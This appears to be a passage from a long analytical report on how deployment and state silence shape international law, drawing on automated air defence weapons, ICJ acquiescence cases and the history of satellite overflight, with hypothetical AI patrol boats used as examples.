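A right that arose from conduct alone would be evidence against this view. Suppose the ICJ held that states may strike armed groups abroad, relying only on the number of past strikes and the lack of protest, even though the attackers had given conflicting reasons or none. If governments then accepted the judgment as correct, the view would be wrong about how custom works. The view would also be doubtful if states generally stopped treating breaches of a prohibition as unlawful, and courts declared the rule extinct, without any state ever having claimed that the law had changed.

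Lachs's example of the early satellites looks like the most promising real counterexample to this view. Whether it is one depends on what governments claimed and accepted at the time.

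## The view that practice governs without becoming law

Some political scientists think both sides of the argument overlook most of what deployment does when they ask whether it creates legal rights and duties. They agree that putting a weapon into service seldom makes law. But soldiers, engineers and officials get used to the weapon, and by the time diplomats discuss a rule, much of what they meant to decide may already seem normal.

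The main advocates of this view are Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss of the University of Southern Denmark. Bode's AutoNorms project, funded by the European Research Council, studies how AI in weapons changes norms on the use of force.

### How a routine becomes a standard

*Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) defines a norm as a standard of appropriateness, which can be a law, a moral principle or just the accepted way of doing a job. Scholars of international relations had mostly studied norms that people argue for in public, such as the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Bode and Huelss argue that norms also grow out of designing a weapon, testing it, training crews on it and using it. Much of this work happens inside companies and armed forces, where the public cannot see it.

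Bode and Huelss distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works in an organisation, such as speed or obedience to orders. Most scholars assume that procedural norms carry out fundamental norms. Bode and Huelss think procedural norms can also change what a fundamental norm means.

One example is the principle that humans should control the use of force. A remotely controlled weapon has to send its data to a person and wait for a command. This takes time, and an enemy can jam the radio link. An armed force therefore has a practical reason to let the machine do more while a person supervises, and its rivals feel pressure to do the same. After enough years, people may take "control" to mean supervision, even though nobody decided to weaken the principle.

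Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, applies this argument to recent political declarations on military AI. Many governments have promised human oversight without saying how much is enough. Bode thinks decades of using older automated weapons have already supplied an answer.

Practice can also undercut a norm that states have openly agreed to. Bode and Huelss (2017) gave the example of unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War, which undermined accepted norms about the conduct of war.

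### The air defence study

Most of the detailed evidence comes from *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence systems. These systems use radar to find incoming aircraft or missiles and shoot them down, and at least 89 states operate them. In manual mode, an operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system can fire at anything that fits its settings, and the operator may have only a few seconds to stop it.

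Bode and Watts catalogued 28 systems, from short-range guns on warships to defences against ballistic missiles. They recorded how quickly each system could respond and how many targets it could track at once. They also examined five fatal shoot-downs involving four systems.

| Date | Aircraft | System | Deaths | What is known about the operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | Iran Air Flight 655 | Aegis, on the USS *Vincennes* | 290 | They decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar |
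| March and April 2003 | A British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 | US Patriot batteries | 3 | The Tornado's attackers had about a minute to decide |
| July 2014 | Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 | Buk, in eastern Ukraine | 298 | They apparently lacked the usual command and radar support |
| January 2020 | Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 | Iranian Tor-M1 | 176 | They had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data |

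The Patriot shoot-downs fit the theory best. The US Army had become so confident in the automatic mode that it gave the system less experienced crews and cut their training. The software then mistook the Tornado for a radar-homing missile. Its criteria covered such missiles worldwide, rather than just the ones Iraq was known to have. Training exercises had already shown that the equipment for telling friend from foe performed poorly, but nobody had fixed it. The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

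The *Vincennes* is a less clear example. Its display correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending. A nearby frigate without Aegis had the same radar data and held its fire. Automation did add to the confusion, because the software had given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft. Bode and Watts blame the difficulty of working with such a complex system. But the crew were also using Aegis under fire for the first time, and stress may explain much of what they did.

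Bode and Watts conclude that operators have gone from controlling these weapons to supervising them. This shift happened gradually, through one upgrade after another. In automatic mode, many short-range systems fire about six seconds after detecting a target. The supervisor may have little to do for long periods, then has to judge in seconds whether the software has made a mistake, often without knowing how it reached its conclusion.

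The study has important limits. Bode and Watts relied on public material, including manufacturers' advertising, and could not see the secret rules on when crews may fire. They do not know whether the Buk and the Tor-M1 were in automatic mode. They also chose the incidents because something had gone wrong, so the study shows how human control can fail but not how often it does.

### From a pattern to a norm

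Bode and Watts infer the norm from what armed forces kept doing, not from any government's statement that a few seconds of supervision is enough. Operators lost influence in many systems over several decades, and specialists in human-machine interaction knew about the problem. After the failures, armed forces changed some screens and procedures but kept automating without asking whether the operator still had a workable job. Bode and Watts conclude that states have tacitly accepted operators' smaller role as appropriate.

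The best example supporting this view is an American law that has, since 1987, barred missile defences from using lethal force without an "affirmative human decision" at an appropriate level of authority. Nobody has defined that phrase. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, thought that in practice little more than a "warm body" at the controls would satisfy it. Daily operation of a weapon seems to have determined what the legal requirement means, without anyone amending the law.

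The wider inference is weaker, because shared interests can explain the practice, as they did in the asylum case. Any navy that faces fast missiles has a reason to automate, whatever it thinks about the proper role of humans. The 28 systems may resemble one another because their designers faced the same problem.

### Why deployment is hard to undo

A deployed system can stay in use despite objections, even if no norm has formed around it, partly because of sunk investment. The Phalanx, the Crotale and the AK-630M, all short-range air defences, entered service between 1978 and 1980, and modernised versions are still in use. By one estimate, buyers have acquired about 850 Phalanx systems. Owners can upgrade these systems more easily than they can start again with a different role for the operator. But Bode and Huelss point out that the US military cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes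 after spending heavily on them, and that one analyst saw a cultural reluctance to let software make attack decisions.

Dependence on automated defences is harder to escape. After the friendly fire of 2003, the US military required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before firing. Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for this, so the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", in Hawley's words. It restored human control but removed much of the protection the system was there to provide. A government that relies on fast automated defences will face a similar loss if it accepts a treaty requiring slow human decisions.

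Technical standards may have a similar effect, though the evidence is thinner. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode says that designers often determine how far people can understand and question a system's output, and that users have limited ability to change this later. At least ten countries besides the United States have bought versions of the Patriot, and they presumably acquired much of its division of work between crew and software. A formal standard could spread such a design choice further, because every manufacturer that followed the standard would build it in.

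Finally, negotiators may leave existing systems out of a new rule. Treaty talks on autonomous weapons have focused on future technology. In 2017 Britain defined an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", a definition that the automated weapons already in service fall far short of. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to operate within meaningful human control. It reasoned that they target munitions in fairly controlled settings and an operator can override them.

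None of this is a formal exemption. The campaign's reasons are sensible, since a gun that shoots down missiles raises fewer moral problems than one that targets people. But if negotiators accept the older systems without examining how their crews work, they may also accept a six-second veto as human control.

States can regulate a weapon even after long use. They agreed on comprehensive rules for chemical weapons only after armies had used them in war. Deployment can make a later ban harder while still leaving states free to adopt one.

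### A norm or only a habit?

A lawyer can object that a norm binds nobody if no state can invoke it in a dispute. If Norland's neighbours closed their ports to its AI patrol boats, for example, Norland could not claim a legal right of entry just because everyone had got used to the boats.

Bode and Huelss wrote in 2018 that American drone practices were "far from meeting the requirements of customary international law" but had still created a status quo that was harder to challenge. In *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, Bode (2023) explains how such practices can affect the law indirectly. She distinguishes the legal order of treaties, custom and other formal standards from a wider normative order that includes unspoken ideas about what is appropriate. When the two diverge, governments have more interpretations to choose from, and the law restrains them less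 even though its text stays the same.

This answer is convincing where the legal text is vague. If states adopt a treaty that requires "human control", someone will have to decide whether supervising a Phalanx qualifies. The parties' conduct under the treaty could then count as subsequent practice, in which case an old routine would help determine what the treaty requires. Where the text is precise, routine has less room to change its meaning.

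Non-binding norms fall between habit and law. This distinction is a reply to the lawyer's other objection, that "norm" may be just a grand word for habit. Governments have written some of these norms down, including the UN's voluntary norms for cyberspace, but the ones that interest Bode are harder to identify because nobody has stated them.

Bode's definition does not fully solve this problem. She thinks norms both tell people what is appropriate and make conduct seem normal. Repetition can make conduct seem normal without establishing that it is appropriate. She gives more weight to a practice when more states take part, and also considers which states they are, but a habit can be widespread among powerful states too.

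Bode is more careful when applying the idea to targeted killing, the planned killing of selected individuals, often by drone. Only a handful of states do this regularly, and many others have said nothing about it. She treats their silence as a source of uncertainty, not as consent. She also doubts that the United States and Israel would accept the practice if every state took it up. For these reasons, she does not call it a shared norm. The 2018 article went further, holding that the American drone programme had already set precedents for "appropriate" killing.

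A practice is a norm only if people use it as a reason for judging someone's conduct, so how they react to a departure from it is a better test than how often they repeat it. Suppose most countries with AI patrol boats have one officer supervise forty of them, and one country assigns an officer to each boat. If nobody cares, the usual arrangement is probably a habit. It is more likely to be a norm if other navies demand an explanation, or if an inquiry into a collision clears an officer because supervising forty boats is accepted practice.

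The evidence from air defence is mixed on this test. The campaigners who cited Phalanx as an example of acceptable control used an existing weapon as a benchmark, which supports Bode and Watts. But the US military treated the Patriot crews' limited role as a fault to correct, even at a high cost.

A dispute about the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that can circle an area before diving into its target, also counts against them. In 2021 UN experts reported that forces in Libya had used it to attack without human supervision. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully performs its missions, although the company had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes. If STM had thought its critics would accept minimal human control, it would have had little reason to claim much more. People still seem to expect, at least in public, more control than some weapons may allow.

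Weapons that do not have to react in seconds would provide a better test. Bode's newer research includes AI decision-support systems, which help armed forces analyse information and choose targets. She finds that their users also struggle to exercise real control, partly because they too have to work fast. If commanders with hours to plan a strike still gave a person only seconds to approve each target, and investigators accepted this as proper care, Bode and Huelss would have much stronger evidence of a norm, because the speed of incoming missiles could not explain such brief reviews.

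## When a state's silence counts as acceptance

Most governments say nothing about most of what other states do. Scharf counts the lack of protest at Truman's seabed claim as support for the claim, while Corten and Bode are reluctant to read silence as consent. If silence readily counts as acceptance, a state that openly deploys a new AI system may only have to wait. Otherwise, it has to persuade other governments to support its claim.

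Lawyers use the term "acquiescence" for acceptance inferred from silence. Azaria (2024) reports in *State Silence as Acceptance* that the International Court of Justice considered a state's silence in 26% of its decisions in the 1950s and in 84% of those between 2010 and 2019.

### The conditions

By default, a state's silence has no legal meaning. Azaria describes acquiescence as a presumption that a court makes because it cannot find out what the silent state really thought. She gives two justifications. A government that ignores a clear claim against its interests probably does accept the claim. Even if it doesn't, lawyers tolerate some wrong guesses because other states need to be certain of their legal position and the law has to be able to develop.

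Before the Lotus case, Italian and Belgian courts had exercised criminal jurisdiction over collisions at sea, and France and Germany had not protested. The judges in Lotus thought the two states were unlikely to have stayed silent if they had believed the courts were acting unlawfully.

Because the presumption can be wrong, courts apply it only under strict conditions. The acting state must make a legal claim, in words or conduct, that is definite enough for others to know what they would be accepting, and it must keep to that claim. In 2021 the International Court of Justice rejected Kenya's argument that Somalia had accepted a sea boundary, partly because Kenya's own legislation contradicted the boundary it claimed. If Norland's coastguard said that its boats only watched ships while its navy claimed a right to search them, other states' silence would not show that they accepted that right.

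The circumstances must also call for a reaction. According to Azaria, this requires at least an assertive and consistent claim about the law that affects the silent state's own rights. A country whose ships never meet Norland's boats has little reason to answer.

The silent state must know of the claim, or be in a position where a court can presume it knew. Silence about secret operations therefore does not count as acceptance, but the acting state need not send formal notice. Azaria thinks a clear legal claim in a television interview or a social media post could be enough in principle, though no court has decided the point. She is stricter about letters reporting self-defence. Members of the Security Council can be presumed to know of a letter once it is in the UN's online system, but other states only after the UN Secretariat publishes it in its digest of the Council's practice.

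The state must also be able to react. In the Kenyan case, the judges took into account that civil war had left Somalia without a fully working government from 1991 to 2005.

Finally, the state must have had a reasonable time to react, though no court has set a fixed period. In a 1984 case, the International Court of Justice held that almost five years of American silence about Canadian exploration permits in the Atlantic was too short to count as acceptance.

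Azaria calls the assessment a "single combined operation", because the factors affect one another. A definite, consistent and widespread claim gives affected states more reason to answer and makes it more likely that they knew of it, so a shorter silence may count as acceptance. Suppose Norland and thirty other states pass the same statute claiming a right to search ships' computers by radio, and then search ships every week. A flag state might have only a few years to object. If one Norland minister suggests in a speech that the law should allow such searches, the flag state could ignore the speech for decades, because even a very long silence cannot make up for the absence of any legal claim.

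### Norway's fishing limits

Norway's northern coast has about 120,000 islands and rocks along it, by Norway's own estimate. Norway measured its waters from straight lines joining the outermost ones, which gave it more sea than following the shore would have. It used this method in published decrees in 1869 and 1889. In 1935 it fixed lines along the whole coast north of the Arctic Circle, and Britain, whose trawlers fished there, later took it to court.

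Britain did not formally protest until July 1933, more than sixty years after the first of those decrees. It argued that it had not known about the Norwegian system. The International Court of Justice (1951) did not believe that a maritime power with a strong interest in North Sea fishing could have missed it. France had asked Norway to explain the 1869 decree within about two months of its issue. Norway had also refused to join an 1882 fisheries convention, partly over how to draw lines across bays, and Britain had tried to persuade it to join. The judges concluded that the system's publicity, other states' toleration, Britain's interest and its "prolonged abstention" would allow Norway to enforce the system against Britain.

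However, the judges also thought that general international law already allowed straight lines on a coast of this kind, so Norway did not depend on silence alone. The case is therefore good authority that silence can confirm a reasonable reading of existing law, but weaker authority that it can overturn a rule.

### The map of Preah Vihear

A 1904 treaty between France, which then controlled Cambodia, and Siam, now Thailand, placed part of the border along a watershed. Siam lacked the technical capacity to map the border, so its members of the joint border commission asked French officers to do it. The resulting map departed from the watershed and put the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia.

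In the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case (1962), the International Court of Justice held that Siam, now Thailand, had accepted a French map that did not bind it when the map was produced. France had sent the map to the Siamese members of the boundary commission, the interior minister and the provincial governors, and none of them objected then or for many years. The minister, Prince Damrong, even thanked the French for it. The judges reasoned that if Siamese officials had accepted the map without checking it, Thailand could not complain later that it was wrong.

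Azaria reads the judgment as implying that two years of silence can count as acceptance where a land border is at stake. The judgment only weakly supports such a short deadline, since the judges also relied on the many years that followed. It is more troubling for weaker states that the judges did not expressly consider whether Siam's lack of technical capacity should excuse its silence.

### The lighthouse on Pedra Branca

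Pedra Branca is a granite island 137 metres long at the eastern entrance to the Singapore Strait. It originally belonged to the Sultanate of Johor, now part of Malaysia. Britain built a lighthouse there between 1850 and 1851, and Singapore later took over running it. Malaysia argued that running a lighthouse on another state's island does not give a state sovereignty over the island.

According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 23 May 2008* (2008), "silence may also speak", but only if the other state's conduct calls for a response. The judges added that, because stable borders matter so much, conduct can transfer territory only if it shows the change "clearly and without any doubt". They decided by twelve votes to four that the island of Pedra Branca had passed to Singapore by 1980.

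The evidence included more than silence. In 1953 Singapore's colonial government had asked Johor about the island's status, and a senior Johor official had replied that Johor did not claim ownership. Singapore later investigated shipwrecks in the surrounding waters and controlled Malaysian officials' access for a survey. Malaysia did not object at the time, and maps it published between 1962 and 1975 showed the island as Singapore's. Middle Rocks, about a kilometre away, stayed Malaysian because none of this conduct concerned it. Likewise, a state that accepted one AI practice would not automatically have accepted a similar one.

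Even the evidence about the island did not convince every judge. The *Joint dissenting opinion of Judges Simma and Abraham* found that Britain and Singapore had never clearly and publicly acted as the island's sovereign, so Johor and Malaysia had nothing to answer. Judge Raymond Ranjeva agreed with the outcome but thought that only Malaysia's silence after independence should count, because the Sultan of Johor could not have opposed Britain during the colonial period.

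The disputes over Norway's waters, Preah Vihear and Pedra Branca each depended on one state's claim to particular land or sea and one other state's response. But custom requires acceptance by a broad and representative group of states, so a state relying on silence would have to show that many governments met the conditions.

Courts can also read silence as disagreement. In some cases a court can act only if the two states are already in dispute, and it may treat an unanswered accusation as a rejected one. Azaria (2024), in *Inferring a 'dispute' from state silence*, examined fifteen decisions where this inference came up and found that its conditions are much like those for acquiescence. Silence therefore does not by default mean acceptance, even where a reaction was due.

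### Who has to object

A state has to speak up when its own rights are at stake. The question is harder when the obligation is owed to all states, as with the ban on the use of force. Suppose a government uses AI-controlled aircraft to bomb a neighbour and offers a new legal justification. Chile, for example, has no direct stake, but the bombing government still owes it respect for the ban.

One argument is that Chile should object, because every state may hold the attacker responsible for breaking such a rule. Azaria disagrees for two reasons. States are free to decide whether to invoke another state's responsibility, so having that right doesn't mean they are expected to speak. And if every state's silence counted as acceptance, the rules that protect all states would be easier to erode.

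The second reason is much stronger than the first, because Britain had no duty to protest about Norway's fishing limits either, and its silence still counted against it. Most states ignore most breaches that do not affect them, and it would be perverse if this made the most important rules the easiest to change. Azaria would look for a particular reason to expect a state to react. Neighbours of the states involved may have one, as do members of the Security Council and states that ask to join its debate.

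Azaria's project asked governments' legal advisers about this in an anonymous questionnaire. They disagreed about whether a state without a direct stake is expected to react, and some did not know. The questionnaire also listed eleven non-legal reasons for staying silent, and respondents had experienced all of them to varying degrees. Azaria did not say how many people answered, and no respondents came from the Asian and Pacific group of states, which includes China, India and Japan, so the survey shows that these reasons are real but not how common they are. Still, if some of the officials responsible for objecting do not know when they should, their silence is poor evidence of what their governments believe.

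The weight of silence also depends on what the acting state wants. The Czech Republic told the International Law Commission that states have less need to react where a rule already exists, because others will treat a departure from it as a breach. Silence should therefore count for least when a state is trying to weaken a prohibition. Where no rule exists, the state may not need anyone's acceptance to act. Silence matters most when the state wants a permissive rule that others must respect.

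Silence also does not amount to permission for a particular operation. Azaria argues in *Not All State Silences 'Speak'* that a court cannot presume a state's consent to an otherwise unlawful act, such as the use of force on its territory. If a government says nothing about a foreign AI-controlled drone attacking a target in its country, the attacker still needs another legal basis.

### Governments with few lawyers

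In 1950 the British jurist Hersch Lauterpacht argued that states had a "duty to protest". He gave special weight to the seabed claims of Britain and the United States, which he called the principal maritime powers. Azaria objects that he ignored the smaller states, which would inevitably stay silent in most such cases. The problem is less severe today because the conditions for treating silence as acceptance are stricter, but a government still needs people to notice a claim, understand it and draft a reply.

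While the International Law Commission was preparing its conclusions on custom, several governments warned that a state's silence may not mean acceptance. In the United Nations' *Comments and observations received from Governments* (2018), the Czech Republic said that states may fail to react for lack of capacity or for diplomatic reasons, and asked the Commission to delete or substantially rewrite the paragraph on silence. The United States also mentioned limited government resources, and wanted silence to count only when a state had kept quiet "out of a sense of legal obligation". That change would have made it harder for the United States to rely on other states' silence. The Netherlands and New Zealand pointed out that governments sometimes protest in private.

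The Commission did not change the paragraph. Prolonged silence can still be evidence of acceptance if the situation called for a response and the silent state was "in a position to react". The final commentary, like the draft, requires "sufficient time and ability to act". It also notes that a state may have other reasons for its inaction. It does not settle whether "ability" includes money, staff and technical knowledge.

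The judgment on Preah Vihear suggests that a state's silence does not count as acceptance if the state could not understand what it was seeing. Azaria proposes taking a state's economic and technical capacity into account when deciding what it can be presumed to have known. A lack of expertise could then excuse a state's silence, whereas Britain's extensive maritime experience counted against it in the Norwegian case. A country with no AI specialists might see Norland's patrol boats every day without realising that their software was searching its ships' computers, so its silence would not count.

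Her proposal does not help a country that understands the claim but whose only two international lawyers are busy with other work. Such a country also cannot rely on explaining why it stayed silent. Azaria finds that international courts have rarely excused silence on grounds such as good neighbourliness, domestic politics or economic pressure.

### Persistent objection

Under the persistent objector rule, a state that objects to a new customary rule while it is forming is not bound by it, even if the rule forms anyway. The objection must be clear, other states must know of it, and the objecting state must maintain it. The objection can consist of words alone. If the state drops the objection, the rule binds it from then on. An objection first made after the rule has formed does not exempt the state.

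The exemption covers only the state that objects. If Norland and many other states established a right to search ships by radio, a persistent objector could keep its own ships exempt, but the right would hold against all other states. If enough states object, no general rule forms.

Governments disagree about how often a state must repeat its objection. The Netherlands told the Commission that a state should not have to repeat it once it has earned the exemption. The Commission kept the requirement but explained that a state need not react every time, only when its silence might suggest that it had given up the objection.

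It is also unclear how often the rule has made a difference. The Commission says that states and courts invoke and recognise it fairly often, whereas South Korea called it one of the most controversial issues in the theory of custom. The best-known support comes from the Norwegian case, where Britain had relied on a ten-mile limit for lines across bays. The court found that the limit was not a general rule, then added that it would not apply to Norway in any event because Norway had always opposed it. Given the first finding, Norway did not need an exemption. The court had made a similar remark about Peru in the 1950 asylum case, also after finding no custom.

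Holding out can also become pointless. The Commission gives the example of opposition to territorial seas of up to twelve miles. Britain and the United States defended a three-mile limit for many years, then claimed twelve miles in the late 1980s. An early written objection takes a small state little effort and could protect it later, but the state first has to notice that a rule is forming.

### Checking an AI deployment

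These questions test whether other states' silence about an AI system amounts to acceptance:

1. Did a government claim a legal right to the conduct, or did it simply deploy the system?
2. Was the claim specific, and did the states relying on it say the same thing?
3. Whose rights or interests did it affect?
4. Did those states know of the claim and what the system did, or can a court fairly presume that they knew?
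5. Were they able to respond?
6. Did they have enough time, given how clear and widespread the claim was?
7. Did any of them object, even privately, or have another credible reason for staying silent?

An unexplained deployment fails the first question, however long it lasts. If all the answers favour the deploying state, it can treat the silent states as having accepted its claim. The claim becomes general custom only if a broad and representative group of states accepts it.

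The fifth question is the most disputed. The International Court of Justice could largely settle it by ruling expressly on whether lacking the staff or expertise to assess a technical claim excuses a state's silence. The court could also decide whether every government is presumed to know about a claim made only online.

Governments could settle who must object without waiting for a court case. Most speakers at Mexico's informal meeting in 2021 thought that silence should not count as acquiescence in claims of self-defence. A General Assembly resolution saying the same would carry far more weight if it had broad support, including from the states that most often use force. The evidence missing for persistent objection is a judgment that finds that a customary rule exists and then exempts a state because it had objected all along.

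## How satellite overflight became lawful

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It passed over other countries without their permission, and no government protested. Ten years later a treaty confirmed that all states may use outer space freely. Satellite overflight should be the clearest example of practice turning into law quickly, if that ever happens, and Lachs relied on it in 1969.

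American officials had been planning for such a precedent since 1955. Their papers, some of which stayed secret until the 1990s, help explain why satellite overflight became lawful but overflight by spy balloons and planes, which did much the same job, did not.

### A satellite to test the law

In 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower asked American scientists how to protect the country from a surprise nuclear attack. The United States knew little about Soviet forces and wanted to photograph them from above. In February 1955 the scientists advised that the first satellites should establish freedom of passage for later military ones, according to a history of the US Air Force's part in space law (Air University, 1999).

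The National Security Council's *NSC 5520* (1955) turned this advice into a policy, which Eisenhower approved that May. The paper proposed a satellite weighing 5 to 10 pounds, at a cost of about $20 million. The satellite was expected to bring scientific benefits and prestige, and to "provide a test of the principle of 'Freedom of Space'". Early studies had found nothing in international law to prevent the launch.

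NSC 5520, the 1955 US policy paper on satellites, called for a launch under international auspices, but only if this involved no "actions which imply a requirement for prior consent" from the countries below. The condition was legally sound, because a state that asks for permission weakens its claim that it doesn't need it. In 1960 the International Court of Justice rejected Portugal's claim to a right to move troops across India because Portugal had always asked for permission.

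Eisenhower's press secretary announced the project in July 1955. *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (1955) presented the satellite as the American contribution to the International Geophysical Year, a 67-nation research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958.

Censors removed the link to espionage from the first version of the policy that historians saw, and in the 1980s two historians guessed what was missing. According to The Space Review's *Tinker, tailor, satellite, spy*, a complete copy later proved them right. The drafters had justified the scientific satellite by citing "intelligence purposes", by which they meant the spy satellites that would follow. The United States was therefore open about the flight it planned but did not disclose why it wanted the precedent.

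### The lawyers' case against a treaty

John Cobb Cooper, an American law professor at McGill University, wanted states to settle the legality of satellite overflight by treaty before anyone launched a satellite. The 1944 Chicago Convention recognises each state's sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, but its drafters did not say where airspace ends. Cooper proposed free passage for all devices above three hundred miles. In April 1956 he told American officials that the United States, by announcing a satellite, had already given up any right to object to foreign ones.

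Cooper and Eisenhower wanted the same freedom. But Air Force lawyers opposed the treaty, and on 9 May 1956 Colonel Paul Norton explained why in a memorandum drafted by one of Cooper's former students. Past treaties had let military aircraft cross another country only with special permission, and Norton expected governments to demand the same for space. He thought the United States would lose most from such a rule because it led in missiles and satellites and its programmes were military. He preferred to let practice set the rules, especially while the United States had "the capability of leading the way in establishing the precedent".

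Norton argued for acting first but accepted that the strategy had a drawback. The United States could act in self-defence to restrict foreign activity in space that threatened its security, but other states could impose similar restrictions on American satellites.

The memorandum was not part of Eisenhower's plan. According to Air University, the White House had not properly explained its policy to the armed forces, so the lawyers reached a compatible position largely on their own.

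The United States then worked to keep the subject off the agenda of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the body that administers the Chicago Convention. At ICAO's June 1956 assembly in Caracas, the American delegation called discussion premature, and most other governments agreed. When ICAO's president raised the question again after Sputnik, American officials replied that early rules "might put unnecessary and undesirable obstacles" in the way of the work. The Air Force's representative, Daggett Howard, added in private meetings that the Soviet Union, then the only state with a satellite, was not a member of ICAO.

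France wanted ICAO to discuss the issue, while Canada preferred the United Nations. The debate moved to the United Nations, where a committee decided in 1959 that fixing the boundary between airspace and outer space was not urgent. Governments still have not agreed on one. The delay probably made satellites easier to accept, because no state had to give up a defined part of its airspace.

### Sputnik and the missing protests

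According to NASA's *Sputnik Night*, Sputnik had crossed the United States twice before Radio Moscow announced it. When several Air Force officers asked General Curtis LeMay, the vice chief of staff, whether to protest that the Soviet Union had violated American sovereignty, he answered, "We were going to orbit their country weren't we?"

Four days after Sputnik's launch, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by establishing freedom of international space, according to NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air*. Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite. Cabinet minutes described by the Eisenhower Foundation also record Quarles saying that Sputnik could weaken later Soviet objections to satellites over Soviet territory.

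The United States might have launched first. Quarles told Eisenhower that the Army could have put up a satellite two years earlier, but officials had kept the satellite project separate from military rockets to stress its peaceful character. It is unclear whether any of them deliberately let the Soviet Union go first.

The Soviet Union weakened its own legal position by launching the first satellite. Until then it had claimed sovereignty over the space above its territory, without an upper limit. After the launch, Soviet officials argued for a while that Sputnik had not flown over any country, because the countries had passed beneath it. This argument got the physics wrong and left the old rule unchanged. But the Soviet Union could hardly keep launching satellites over other countries and still insist that they needed its consent to do the same.

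Air University treats the silence after Sputnik as the first custom of space law, which became firm when later satellites also drew no objection. But the silence about Sputnik does not by itself show that states accepted a legal rule, because although every government knew about the satellite, nobody had claimed a general legal right to put it there. Both superpowers had announced their satellite plans beforehand, so other governments may have been agreeing only to scientific research during the International Geophysical Year. American silence is better evidence of acceptance, because officials considered a protest and dropped it to protect their own plans. But they did so in private, and other states could see only that the United States launched its own satellite in January 1958.

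### The balloons and the U-2

In January 1956 the US Air Force began releasing balloons with automatic cameras from sites in Europe, knowing that the wind would carry them over the Soviet Union. It launched 516. The Soviet Union and several Eastern European governments protested. American officials said the balloons were for studying the weather and the cameras were for photographing clouds. The Soviet Union then put captured balloons on display.

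Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the ownership of the upper air "a disputable question under international law". This could have been the start of a legal claim, but he agreed to stop the balloon flights instead of defending them. When the Air Force proposed higher-flying balloons that March, Eisenhower refused.

The U-2, a spy plane that flew at about 70,000 feet, first crossed the Soviet Union in July 1956. The Soviet government protested within a week. The CIA had again prepared a cover story about weather research. Two of Eisenhower's scientific advisers wanted the government to admit responsibility if it lost a plane, and to say that the flights guarded against surprise attack, but nobody acted on the idea.

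On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane near Sverdlovsk. American officials said it was a weather research plane, and the Soviet government then revealed that it had captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Eisenhower accepted responsibility, defended the flights as necessary and ended them, but he did not claim that international law allowed them. The UN Security Council rejected a Soviet resolution condemning the flights by seven votes to two. But a state can decline to condemn an ally without accepting its conduct as lawful, and nearly four years of overflights had created no new right.

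The United States used balloons, planes and satellites for the same purpose, to photograph Soviet territory, but the law treated them differently because of where they flew. Balloons and planes flew in airspace, where the rule was clear and the Soviet Union defended it, while satellites flew above airspace, where nobody had established a rule.

The airspace rule has lasted. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across its territory. China called it a civilian weather airship blown off course and expressed regret that it had entered American airspace. The United States had given almost the same excuse for its own balloons over China in 1956, and neither country claimed a right to send balloons over the other.

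### How spy satellites gained acceptance

Three and a half months after the Soviet Union shot down Powers, the United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite. It ran the programme under the name Discoverer and described it as scientific.

American officials had considered a public claim of right, much like Truman's in 1945. In 1958 Loftus Becker, the State Department's legal adviser, proposed a presidential proclamation that reconnaissance satellites were lawful if they did not interfere with activities on the ground. Military lawyers worried that its wording might restrict other programmes or prevent the United States from objecting to foreign satellites that disrupted its communications, and the president never issued the proclamation.

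In 1962, the Soviet Union asked the United Nations to declare that using satellites to gather intelligence over foreign territory was incompatible with humanity's aims in space. It objected to the purpose of the overflight because Sputnik had already made it difficult to object to overflight itself.

President John F. Kennedy approved a new policy that July. A declassified document from the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs American spy satellites, lists the policy's aims. The United States would keep its freedom to operate the satellites, prevent political or physical interference and avoid disclosing details, while still working towards disarmament and cooperation in space.

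In December 1962 the American delegate Albert Gore Sr. argued at the United Nations that observation from space was as lawful as observation from the high seas, and that any nation could use satellites for it. The programme stayed secret, but the legal claim was now public, and it applied to the Soviet Union as much as to the United States.

The Soviet Union repeated its objection in the spring of 1963 and dropped it later that year. It had flown its first successful photographic satellite in April 1962, so the ban it was proposing would have covered its own programme. That is the most likely reason it dropped the objection, although its diplomats did not give that reason.

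In 1972 the two countries went further by promising, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", a euphemism for spy satellites and similar equipment. The treaty gave satellites that checked compliance with it legal protection, at least between the two countries.

American secrecy did not prevent satellite overflight from becoming lawful, because the Soviet Union knew enough about the satellites to object at first and later to drop its objections. The National Security Archive's *Secret Spacecraft* recounts that some American officials still thought greater openness would help legitimise reconnaissance from space by removing the stigma of espionage. The case suggests that other governments must know what a deploying state is doing and what right it claims, but that the state can keep much of the technical detail secret.

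### From resolutions to a treaty

After Sputnik, the two superpowers mainly debated whether rules for space could be based on air law. According to Koroma (2011), an International Court of Justice judge who lectured on this history, they were most concerned with the legal status of space and its military uses. Rules modeled on air law could have let each state forbid satellites from passing over its territory.

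In December 1961, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution stating that outer space was free for all states to explore and use, and that no state could appropriate it. Two years later it unanimously adopted a longer declaration of legal principles, which left out the ban on reconnaissance that the Soviet Union had wanted. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty then made the main principles binding on its parties. Lachs chaired the UN subcommittee that worked on these texts. The UN's space office includes the treaty in *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*.

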